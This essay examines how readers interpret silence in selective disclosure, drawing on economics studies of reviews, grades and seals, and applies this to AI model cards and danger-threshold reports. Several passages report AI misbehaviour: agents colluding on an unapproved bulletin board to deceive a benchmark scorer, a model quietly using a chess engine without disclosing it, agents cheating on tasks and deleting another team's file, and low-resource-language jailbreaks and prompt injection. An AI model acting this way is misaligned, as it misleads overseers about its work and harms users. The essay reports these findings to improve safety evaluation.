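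People may also expect more fakes to be labeled than actually are. Those who hear that the EU now requires labels on deepfakes may not know that private individuals are exempt. If a new law makes users trust unlabeled pictures more before platforms have labeled many more fakes, the threshold will rise faster than coverage.

Average belief can also fall without harm falling, because the formula counts every fake equally, but a few reach far more people than the rest. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. If nine fakes get 100,000 views each and a tenth fake gets 10 million, a platform that labels only the first nine has 90 percent coverage, but its labels appear in only 8 percent of views. With the German effect sizes, belief averaged over all views would rise by about 0.01. Harm also depends on what a fake shows, since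 believing in a fake celebrity photograph usually matters less than believing in a fake explosion.

Finally, the formula leaves out true items, which also gain from a missing label. If belief in them rises by the same I, the gap between average belief in true and false items widens by

I − [(1 − k)I − kW] = k(I + W),

which is positive at any coverage above zero. By this measure, labels help people tell true from false even below the break-even point, because belief rises more for true items than for false ones on average. That conclusion requires that labels appear only on false items, but AI labels also appear on accurate posts with AI-made illustrations and lower belief in those.

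## How people read silence when the seller chooses what to disclose

A platform usually leaves a post unlabeled because nobody checked it or the detection software missed it. A company reporting on its own product may leave out a result because it was bad. Developers of AI models are in this position when they write model cards and threshold reports, and in theory their readers should take silence as bad news. Economists have studied whether people do this, using laboratory games and data on films, restaurants and websites. None of these studies involved AI models, but most are closer to the case of a missing test result than the experiments on headlines are, because someone with a stake in the outcome decided what to show.

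### Too little suspicion

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver acted on what the sender did or didn't disclose. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so silence was bad news. Many receivers still weren't suspicious enough and thought the hidden information was better than it was. Their actions matched the beliefs they stated, so they weren't just acting carelessly on a correct view of what silence meant.

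How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Unraveling was therefore incomplete, as theory predicts when receivers overestimate the quality of what senders withhold.

Receivers in this game had to work out for themselves when a sender would stay silent. Enke (2020) removed that difficulty in *What You See Is All There Is* by telling participants exactly how a computer chose what to hide. They had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants couldn't start until they had correctly answered questions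 about this rule. Those who guessed "above 100" could therefore work out that every hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average.

In one round, participants saw 150 first, and those who guessed high then saw 110, 150 and 110, while two numbers stayed hidden. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives an estimate of (520 + 140) / 6, or 110, while ignoring them gives 520 / 4, or 130. A control group of 38 people, whose screens showed a 70 for each hidden number, estimated 109.8 on average. The 74 people who had to remember the hidden numbers averaged 119.4, almost half of the 20-point error they would have made by ignoring those numbers entirely.

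Enke scored each estimate across all eight rounds from 0 (fully corrected) to 1 (hidden numbers ignored). The group with hidden numbers scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. But just over half of the participants in this and two similar versions of the experiment used a stable approach, and 87 percent of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers. An audience that seems to make half the necessary allowance for silence may therefore be a mixture of readers who allow for it fully and others who ignore it.

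The computer in this experiment had nothing to sell and was as likely to hide high numbers as low ones, so the results show that people neglect missing information even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game in which people could learn from the outcomes of others. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense if skilled investors fund only good projects, because the visible outcomes will then be much better than those of the typical available project. Similarly, a developer that is good at predicting which tests its model will pass could give a naive reader a more favorable impression of the model than a developer that picks tests at random.

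### What brings a missing result to mind

People might ignore hidden numbers because they can't work out how to allow for them, or because they never think of them. Enke's follow-up experiments mostly favor the second explanation. In one, participants saw four of eight numbers, chosen at random by the computer, so they had no slanted selection to correct and only had to remember that each hidden number was worth 100 on average. Many still averaged only the four they could see, and their pattern of errors was statistically indistinguishable from that in the main experiment. Most people could also do the necessary arithmetic. When Enke asked directly what ten numbers would average if all were above 100, or all below it, almost 80 percent answered correctly.

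When a one-line hint reminded participants to pay attention to the numbers the computer was not showing them, the median score fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. The median fell further than the average, which suggests that the hint largely corrected the error for many participants and did little for others.

Complicated figures made the neglect worse. In two further versions, any number hidden after a high guess had to be a 70, so allowing for it was equally easy in both. The numbers above 100 were all 130 in the simple version, but took six values, such as 104, 136 and 148, in the complex one. Neglect scores were 0.25 to 0.29 lower in the simple version. Participants given the complex numbers spent longer on the task and still forgot the missing 70s more often, perhaps because adding up the visible numbers took all their attention. Someone reading two hundred pages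 of test scores may have the same difficulty, although system card readers seldom have to calculate anything from them.

Naming the missing attributes also worked in the car experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues. In the older study of why cars fail to start, the vague catch-all "all other problems" was far less effective. Enke's hint was equally vague, but his participants knew that there were six numbers and what the average value of a hidden one was. A reader of a model card doesn't know how many tests the developer ran or what an unpublished result usually looks like. A list of the missing tests would therefore probably help more than a general reminder at the top of the card.

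### Films that critics have not seen

When a studio releases a film without first showing it to critics, a practice known as a cold opening, moviegoers face a real seller's silence. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics. Critics' ratings, available by the Monday after release, averaged 32 percentile points lower for these films than for the others.

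If moviegoers drew the right conclusion from the missing reviews, a cold opening should earn no more than a reviewed film of the same quality. Brown and colleagues found that films without reviews earned 20 to 30 percent more in the United States, after adjusting for ratings, budget, advertising, genre, the number of theaters and other differences. Fans also rated these films lower than the critics' scores would predict, perhaps because they had expected something better when they bought their tickets. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) analyzed 1,303 of the films and estimated the extra revenue at 10 to 30 percent.

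The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which people follow the unraveling argument for only a few steps. A moviegoer who takes no steps treats the missing review as an accident and expects an average film, so a studio that assumes moviegoers think this way will hide every below-average film. Each further step lowers moviegoers' expectations and leaves studios fewer films worth hiding. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, estimated that moviegoers take one or two steps.

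Studios would withhold about half of their films from critics if they thought moviegoers inferred nothing from missing reviews, yet they withheld only about one in nine. They seem to have overestimated how much moviegoers infer, while senders in the laboratory game judged their audience correctly. Studios may have learned over time, since the share of films they withheld rose from about 6 percent in 2000–2005 to about 18 percent in 2006–2009.

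It is less certain that the missing reviews caused the extra revenue. The estimated premium on the opening weekend was only 6 percent in the first six years, which could easily have been due to chance, and about 35 percent in the last four. Studios also chose which films to withhold from critics, and a far larger share of the withheld films were horror or suspense. If audiences for those films never read reviews, a studio loses nothing by skipping the critics, and the films may earn more for reasons unrelated to misreading silence. Adjusting for genre removes only part of this problem, because studios may also choose this way within a genre. Brown and colleagues warn that they have no evidence of a causal link.

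The earlier draft reports no extra revenue in foreign markets or from DVD sales, which supports their interpretation. Reviews usually exist by the time a film comes out on DVD, so the advantage may have lasted only until reviews appeared.

### How much silence gives away

Readers can also be too suspicious. Since October 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, have been able to choose whether to receive a hygiene grade from A to D, which the county posts online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) examined about 65,000 routine inspections under this system. The county also posts the violations found in every inspection, so the researchers could work out what grades the restaurants that declined one would have received.

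Only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants posted 66 percent of As, 49 percent of Bs and 30 percent of Cs and Ds, so a missing grade was only a weak sign of a lower one. Of the inspections without a posted grade, 49 percent would have earned an A, so a diner who assumed that a missing grade meant a grade below A would have been wrong about half the time. These rates imply that about 61 percent of all inspections deserved an A. A diner who saw no grade should therefore have lowered their estimate of the chance of an A from 61 to 49 percent, and one who saw that a grade was posted but had not yet read it should have raised their estimate to about 70 percent.

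Restaurants had to decide before the inspection began, so their choice was more like a developer's decision whether to run a test than a decision to withhold a result. They could often guess the outcome, since 73 percent of those with an A earned another at the next inspection. But some restaurants probably stayed silent for more ordinary reasons, perhaps because the manager was away when the inspector arrived or didn't want to decide on the spot.

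Restaurants with the best A results disclosed less often than those with weaker As, about 60 percent of the time compared with 67 percent. Bederson and colleagues attribute this to "countersignaling", in which the best sellers stay silent to set themselves apart from average ones that are eager to prove themselves. Their example is a job candidate who expects a glowing reference and so doesn't bother to mention good grades. This only works if the audience has another source of information, such as the reference or a restaurant's online reviews. Outsiders usually have no such source for a dangerous ability that only the developer can test, so countersignaling would be a weak excuse for a gap in a model card.

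The study examined restaurants' choices and did not measure diners' beliefs. The county also made nondisclosure easy to see by writing "not participating" where the grade would have been. Model cards seldom have an equivalent line for tests the developer declined to run.

A missing seal of approval can be even less informative than a missing grade. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal with sites that did not, covering about half a million popular sites and two seals. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs each site offered to check them for spyware.

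| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so a well-informed user would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. Users could learn almost nothing from its absence, because fewer than one site in five hundred had it. About 97.5 percent of all sites were trustworthy, and the figure for sites without the seal was the same to two decimal places.

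Edelman attributes the result to the kinds of sites that apply. Dubious sites have much to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied largely on applicants' own statements, and the applicants paid for their certification. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything in response. The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of members in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behavior.

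BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its members did better in the simple comparison, but that result rests on three untrustworthy sites. When Edelman looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, the estimate for this seal turned negative too, though it was not statistically significant. The data are too limited to say whether the stricter seal was a useful signal.

TRUSTe disputed the findings on its blog. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said it sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. It also wrote that two of the four members Edelman had singled out were no longer in its program and that a database error had put a third on its list. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But an overly strict test would affect sites both with and without the seal, so it could explain the gap between them only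 if it was harder on the kinds of sites that seek certification. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, which had the most ways to fail.

The complaint about authority on privacy is partly that TRUSTe certified only privacy practices. Its rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or ban spyware from its downloads, so a site could follow them and still flood its users with junk mail. Edelman argues that people took the seal as a sign of good business in general, but he measured how websites behaved, not what users believed. His evidence that the seal persuaded people is indirect. Hundreds of firms kept paying for it, and they could easily test whether it increased their sales.

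### Why Chrome began to mark the failures

A browser maker can choose whether to mark pages that pass a check or pages that fail it. Google's Chrome once showed a padlock and the word "Secure" on pages with an encrypted connection, and no comparable warning on most others. In September 2016 Google announced that it would gradually mark unencrypted pages "Not secure", because users in studies had not taken the lack of a "secure" icon as a warning. By July 2018 Chrome showed the new label on all unencrypted pages, and that September it dropped the word "Secure" from encrypted ones.

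Marking failures works well here because the browser checks every page. A page without a warning has passed, so users are right to feel reassured about the connection. A missing warning on an AI model could not offer the same assurance, because nobody can run every conceivable safety test on it.

Even with complete coverage, people misjudged what the browser padlock covered. It meant that the connection was encrypted, which stops outsiders from reading what a user sends to a site, but the site itself may belong to a thief. In 2023 Google replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. It explained that nearly all phishing sites by then used encrypted connections, and that only 11 percent of participants in its 2021 research understood what the padlock meant.

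### Expert readers, repeated reports and press coverage

Experts should be less prone to these mistakes because they already know what a report should contain, but the evidence for this is modest. It comes from a small group of people who knew a lot about bicycles, studied by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, and from a correlation in Enke's data between better school grades and less neglect. Neither study tested professionals on their own subject.

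Experts can also fail to be suspicious of a seller. In 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private certification of websites as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, naming TRUSTe and BBBOnLine as examples. Its officials had far more time and knowledge than an ordinary user. But certification was new then, and by Edelman's figures few early members were untrustworthy. An evaluator who knows which tests to expect in a model card will probably notice when one is missing, but may still be unable to tell whether the developer skipped the test or left out a result it disliked.

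Repetition helps readers only if they find out what was withheld. The receivers studied by Jin and colleagues were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly see what it hid. In Enke's experiment, feedback on six practice rounds made no difference, possibly because participants learned the true average but not which step in their reasoning had gone wrong. They also guessed too high in some rounds and too low in others, so no simple rule such as "guess lower" would have fixed their errors, whereas the sender in Jin and colleagues' game always wanted to hide the same kind of news.

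Moviegoers learn how good a film is within hours, by watching it. Even so, the estimated premium for unreviewed films was larger in the later years. Readers of model cards are in a worse position, because an untested danger may take years to appear or may never appear. By a developer's tenth system card, they will know what its cards usually contain and may notice when a familiar test disappears. But they won't know what the missing results would have been unless an outsider runs the tests or the developer publishes the results later.

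Press coverage could hide a gap or expose it. Enke points out that news reports favor events over non-events, and a journalist who summarizes a system card will naturally write about the tests in it. Readers of the article then see only some of the tests the seller chose to disclose. Coverage can also fade quickly. Bederson and colleagues found only a few local news articles about Maricopa County's grades, all from around the time the policy began.

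A reporter who names a missing test, on the other hand, helps readers in roughly the way the one-line hint helped Enke's participants. Reporting only that critics disagree with the developer might help less. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke showed participants the estimates of two other people who had received the same information, then let them revise their own. Most kept their original answer. They weren't given the reasons for the other estimates, so an article that explains why a critic thinks the risk is higher might be more persuasive.

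## Model cards: which risks are tested and which are left out

A gap in a model card is easy to spot only if the reader knows what the card should contain. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that first proposed model cards, asked developers to publish a short document with each trained model. The document would give the model's intended uses, its data and how well it worked for different groups of people, because an average score can hide poor results for some of them. One sample card, for software that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for men and women and for younger and older people.

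A careful reader could list most of the ways that software with a single function might fail. Nobody has such a list for a model that writes code, answers medical questions and sends email on its own, so the developer has to choose which dangers to test for.

### Recent cards from four developers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through their system card section by section, including parts on testing by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. The other cards in the table below are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026). OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Google's Flash models are its faster, cheaper line, so a shorter card is unsurprising. The middle column gives examples,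 not a full list.

| Model | Risks with reported results | How the developer words a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Biological threats, cyberattacks, hijacking of agents by hidden instructions, influence campaigns, cheating on tasks | Problems in a biology trial were "not necessarily attributable to model capability" |
| GPT-6 Astra | Misaligned behavior, reasoning about how it will be graded, harmful requests | "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" |
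| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Summaries, with full results for Google's frontier models in separate reports | May have "general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations" |
| Grok 4.20 | Malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Tests use single-agent mode "unless stated" |

OpenAI's sentence describes what its tests can establish, while Google's describes the model in terms that would fit almost any language model, so readers can't learn from it which tests are missing. OpenAI expanded its discussion of limits on September 9, six days after it published the card, and anyone who read only the first version missed the additions. In its short summary for a wider audience, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison doesn't show how often either model fails.

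Developers also categorize dangers differently. xAI assesses three dual-use dangers: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also tracks three categories, but it has no separate one for manipulation and includes AI self-improvement, which has no category of its own on xAI's list.

Some model cards name risks but leave the details to other documents. Google DeepMind refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, an earlier model, for more on the known limitations of Gemini 3.7 Flash. For Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which helps robots understand their surroundings, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for limitations and to a figure in a blog post for robot safety results. A list of limitations written for a general-purpose model is unlikely to cover the risk that a robot misjudges its distance from someone's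 hand.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* explains that the company publishes full results in separate safety reports and only summarizes them in model cards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* makes the same observation about Gemini 3 Pro, whose safety case is spread over a model card, a frontier safety report and a supplement on methods. A result missing from a Google model card may therefore be in another document, so a reader who took the gap as bad news, as the theory of selective disclosure recommends, would sometimes be wrong.

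### What audits of many developers found

Leading developers now publish more about their models' dangerous abilities than they did in early 2025. Reporting on most other subjects has shrunk or was never good.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the tests that AI companies had reported by July 2025. On deception, Google reported five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and seven of how well it reasons about its own situation. OpenAI reported only outside tests, by Apollo Research. The list gives "None" for three other companies. In its wider *AI Safety Index*, published the same month, the institute found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

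The institute also counted the pages in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of its 122 pages, 36 covered frontier risks and about ten covered other safety tests. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had more than two hundred pages. Length is a crude measure of coverage, since a long card can describe the same few dangers in more detail. If Enke's finding about complicated figures carries over, length also makes gaps harder to notice.

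In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. In July 2023, it had promised the White House a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art (Fortune, 2025). The card it published later also drew complaints, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" (Fortune, 2025). The number of cards has since grown quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 53, and the company published or updated 27 of them in 2026. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company writes that it now includes more essential information than before.

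On a broader measure of transparency, by contrast, companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The two years are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition added indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Some of the fall may come from harder questions and less open newcomers rather than from companies becoming more secretive.

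Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied subjects that dangerous-capability tests leave out, such as bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. They compared 186 developer reports published at a model's release with 183 later evaluations from other sources. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content much better, but they could not fill the gaps on data sources, labor or the cost of training, because only the developer has those facts. In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

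Developers publish even less about the safety testing of products built on top of models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. For 25 of them, the developer had published no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Developers that do mention outsiders may not name them. The index's entry for Gemini quotes Google's statement that "external raters" help to look for unknown problems, and notes that Google does not say who they are.

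Reviews with quite different samples have found gaps in reporting on environmental impact. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, studied cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model. Card writers filled in the training section most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Many of these writers are hobbyists or small teams, so their reasons for leaving a section blank are probably more innocent than a large company's.

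### How a reported result can be partial

A model card may list a danger but cover only part of it. A test result applies to a particular version of the model, with particular instructions and tools, and people may use the model in other ways.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A test of how well those safeguards stop dangerous requests to Fable would therefore provide little evidence about Mythos. Sometimes most of the evidence about one model comes from another. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying traits. If the judgment about Fable 5 were wrong,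 the one about Opus 5 would be in doubt too.

Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some tests on suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions for the model there. Businesses that use the model through Anthropic's API write their own system prompts, so they would not automatically get the fix. Someone choosing a model for a counseling service would need the test results without that prompt.

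Safeguards that hold in English can fail in other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and obtained harmful answers 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the English originals. The gap may be much smaller in newer models, but testing them only in English would not show whether it is.

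Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and xAI tested the single-agent mode except where it says otherwise. Tests of a single agent cannot reveal what agents do when they cooperate. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

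The wording of a task can reverse a test result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" and gave it a computer on which it could run a chess engine. The model used the engine in all 20 runs and never mentioned this in its final answer. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In five more runs, the model never used the engine and lost every game. The samples are small, but if the wording made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tries. A model card that reported only one version of the test would make the model look either habitually dishonest or scrupulous, depending on the version.

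Tests with people are usually small because they are expensive. In one part of the Mythos 5.2 biology trial that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Even if those 16 were a random sample of similar experts, the true share could be anywhere from about 54 to 96 percent. The participants were also guessing about work they had not done, so a comparison group working without the model would give firmer evidence.

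### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a developer reports that an agent never deleted a user's files without permission in 300 independent runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049) of producing that result.

Statisticians turn this into an upper limit by finding the failure rate p at which a clean record has exactly a 5 percent chance:

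(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Readers of a model card can't tell how much evidence "no failures observed" provides unless the developer gives the number of test runs. An agent that fails on average once in a thousand runs has a 74 percent chance of passing 300 test runs in a row. If customers then run it a million times a day, it will fail about a thousand times a day.

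The 1 percent limit also assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer tried 30 tasks ten times each, and the task alone determines whether the agent fails, the 300 runs provide only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to 9.5 percent of tasks. Even with independent runs, the limit doubles from 1 percent to about 2 percent if the scoring method misses half of all failures.

These figures apply only if the agent faces the same kinds of task as in the test. 300 clean runs provide no statistical limit for another language, another set of tools or a group of agents working together. Hoang's chess experiment shows how much even a small change can matter.

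### An outside measure with gaps of its own

Independent testers can run the same test on many companies' models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, with reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. One benchmark covers 25 scenarios and measures the average share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent.

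Faisal explains that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which is about as much uncertainty as 140 independent runs would leave. Small gaps near the top of the ranking could be due to chance, but the large ones are convincing, such as the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8 percent of runs.

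Running the same scenarios more times would make the scores more precise but would not test new situations. If Gray Swan had drawn its 25 scenarios at random from all similar situations, an agent that never cheated in the 25 could still cheat in up to 11 percent of the full set. But the company's researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so it is hard to say what larger set they represent.

Gray Swan has run the cheating benchmark on only 20 of the 78 models, compared with 54 for its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The number of results also varies by model. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. If Gray Swan keeps its promise to publish every result, a blank means only that Gray Swan has not run the test, whereas a blank in a developer's own card may mean that the developer left out a bad result.

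None of the tracker's nine risk areas is specifically for nuclear weapons or AI self-improvement. Models that do well on one benchmark may also do badly on another. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating scores, but Google's newest models are among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A reader who took a low cheating score as a sign of general safety could pick the wrong model for a job that involves reading strangers' email.

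Even a published score can sound more reassuring than it should. Gray Swan gives Astra a 1.4 percent chance of letting a chemical weapons request through "within one attempt". But a determined person can try again, and if attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Faisal adds that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure, so the real chance might be higher.

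Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has some reason to avoid offending potential customers, though a developer has more reason to make its own model look good.

### What readers make of the gaps

No published study appears to have tested how people interpret gaps in a model card. Such a study would give some readers a card with some tests missing and others the same card with those gaps pointed out, then ask both groups how safe they think the model is. The experiments on consumer products and hidden numbers suggest that the first group would rate the model as safer, but those experiments involved different readers, shorter documents and lower stakes.

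The closest evidence from model cards is a study in which Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular Hugging Face models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads then tended to rise, so better documentation may make a model more attractive. The study did not separate the effect of favorable information in a card from the effect of having a card at all, and people may download a model without believing it is safe.

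Regular reviewers have an advantage over ordinary readers, but their habits may lead them to miss some gaps. Mowshowitz writes that, having read many system cards, he concentrates on what is new. That approach is unlikely to reveal a danger the company has never tested for, because the earlier cards left it out too.

### Why developers leave results out

Publishing some results could help people do harm. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might serve as a guide, which is one reason Anthropic has given for redacting its risk reports. That risk is a strong reason to withhold the method, but a weaker reason to hide that a test took place. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but it publishes the scores.

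Another reason is the time that testing takes. The Mythos 5.2 biology trial had two scenarios, each with 16 participants working for up to 16 hours, so it could take up to 512 hours of people's time before any expert graded the reports. Repeating this for every update would be wasteful if the update changed little. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google accordingly promises a detailed technical report only once per model family. Kevin Bankston, the expert who called Google's card meager, objected that this might leave out versions adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity. He warned that such versions can behave very differently from the original model, Fortune reports. Saving time is a good reason to skip tests only if someone has checked that the update really is small.

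A company may also say that a model doesn't need a full report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That makes sense for dangers that grow with ability, such as help with novel weapons, if the company has thoroughly tested a stronger model. It makes less sense for everyday harms. Fable 5 was more capable than its predecessors but did worse on some self-harm tests, so a weaker model can't be assumed to be safer, or more dangerous, in every respect.

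Google has used a model's unfinished status in a similar way. It has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and explains in a note on its list that it released the model only as an experiment. It postponed the technical report for Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model was generally available. A report on an early version may soon be out of date, because early versions change. But the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could be harmed by it, whatever Google called the release.

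Finally, some tests aren't good enough to publish with confidence. In Hoang's experiment, using a chess engine may not have been cheating, since nothing in the original instructions excluded tools from "your ability". A developer could reasonably worry that a headline number from such a test would mislead people more than publishing nothing. It can still publish the number and explain its doubts, as Anthropic did with an inconclusive result on manipulation by Mythos 5.1. If developers withhold weak tests only when the results look bad, readers won't be able to tell whether the developers are being scientifically cautious or hiding something.

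## Reports that a model is below a danger threshold

The verdict of a threshold report is easier to remember and repeat than the test results behind it. But someone who hears only "not reached" doesn't learn how close the model came or how thoroughly the developer tested it.

### How developers arrive at a verdict

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets out the procedure in advance. The developer picks the dangers it will track and describes the ability that would make each one serious. It then tests the model and decides whether the model has each ability.

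| Framework | Dangers tracked | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | Capability thresholds, plus a rating of the remaining risk such as "low" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "High" (could worsen existing routes to severe harm) and "Critical" (could open new ones) |
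| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Critical capability levels", with lower alert thresholds |

Many of the tests can only rule out a dangerous ability. Testers set tasks that are easier than building a weapon, such as exam questions about viruses, and reason that a model that fails them could not help anyone build one. A model that passes may still be useless in a laboratory. An easy test therefore only lets a developer report "not reached" or "cannot rule out". To conclude "reached", the developer needs evidence that is more expensive to gather, such as an uplift trial.

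OpenAI, like Anthropic with CB-1, has acted before it had that evidence. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to give early notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

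Easy tests stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. Webull reports that by August 2026 this had begun to happen to Anthropic's most concrete tests for automated research. Anthropic still concluded that its models did not meet the threshold, but with less confidence than before. It judged that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

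Developers then have to rely more on judgment. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed internal users of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which probably changed little. METR's larger objections were that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

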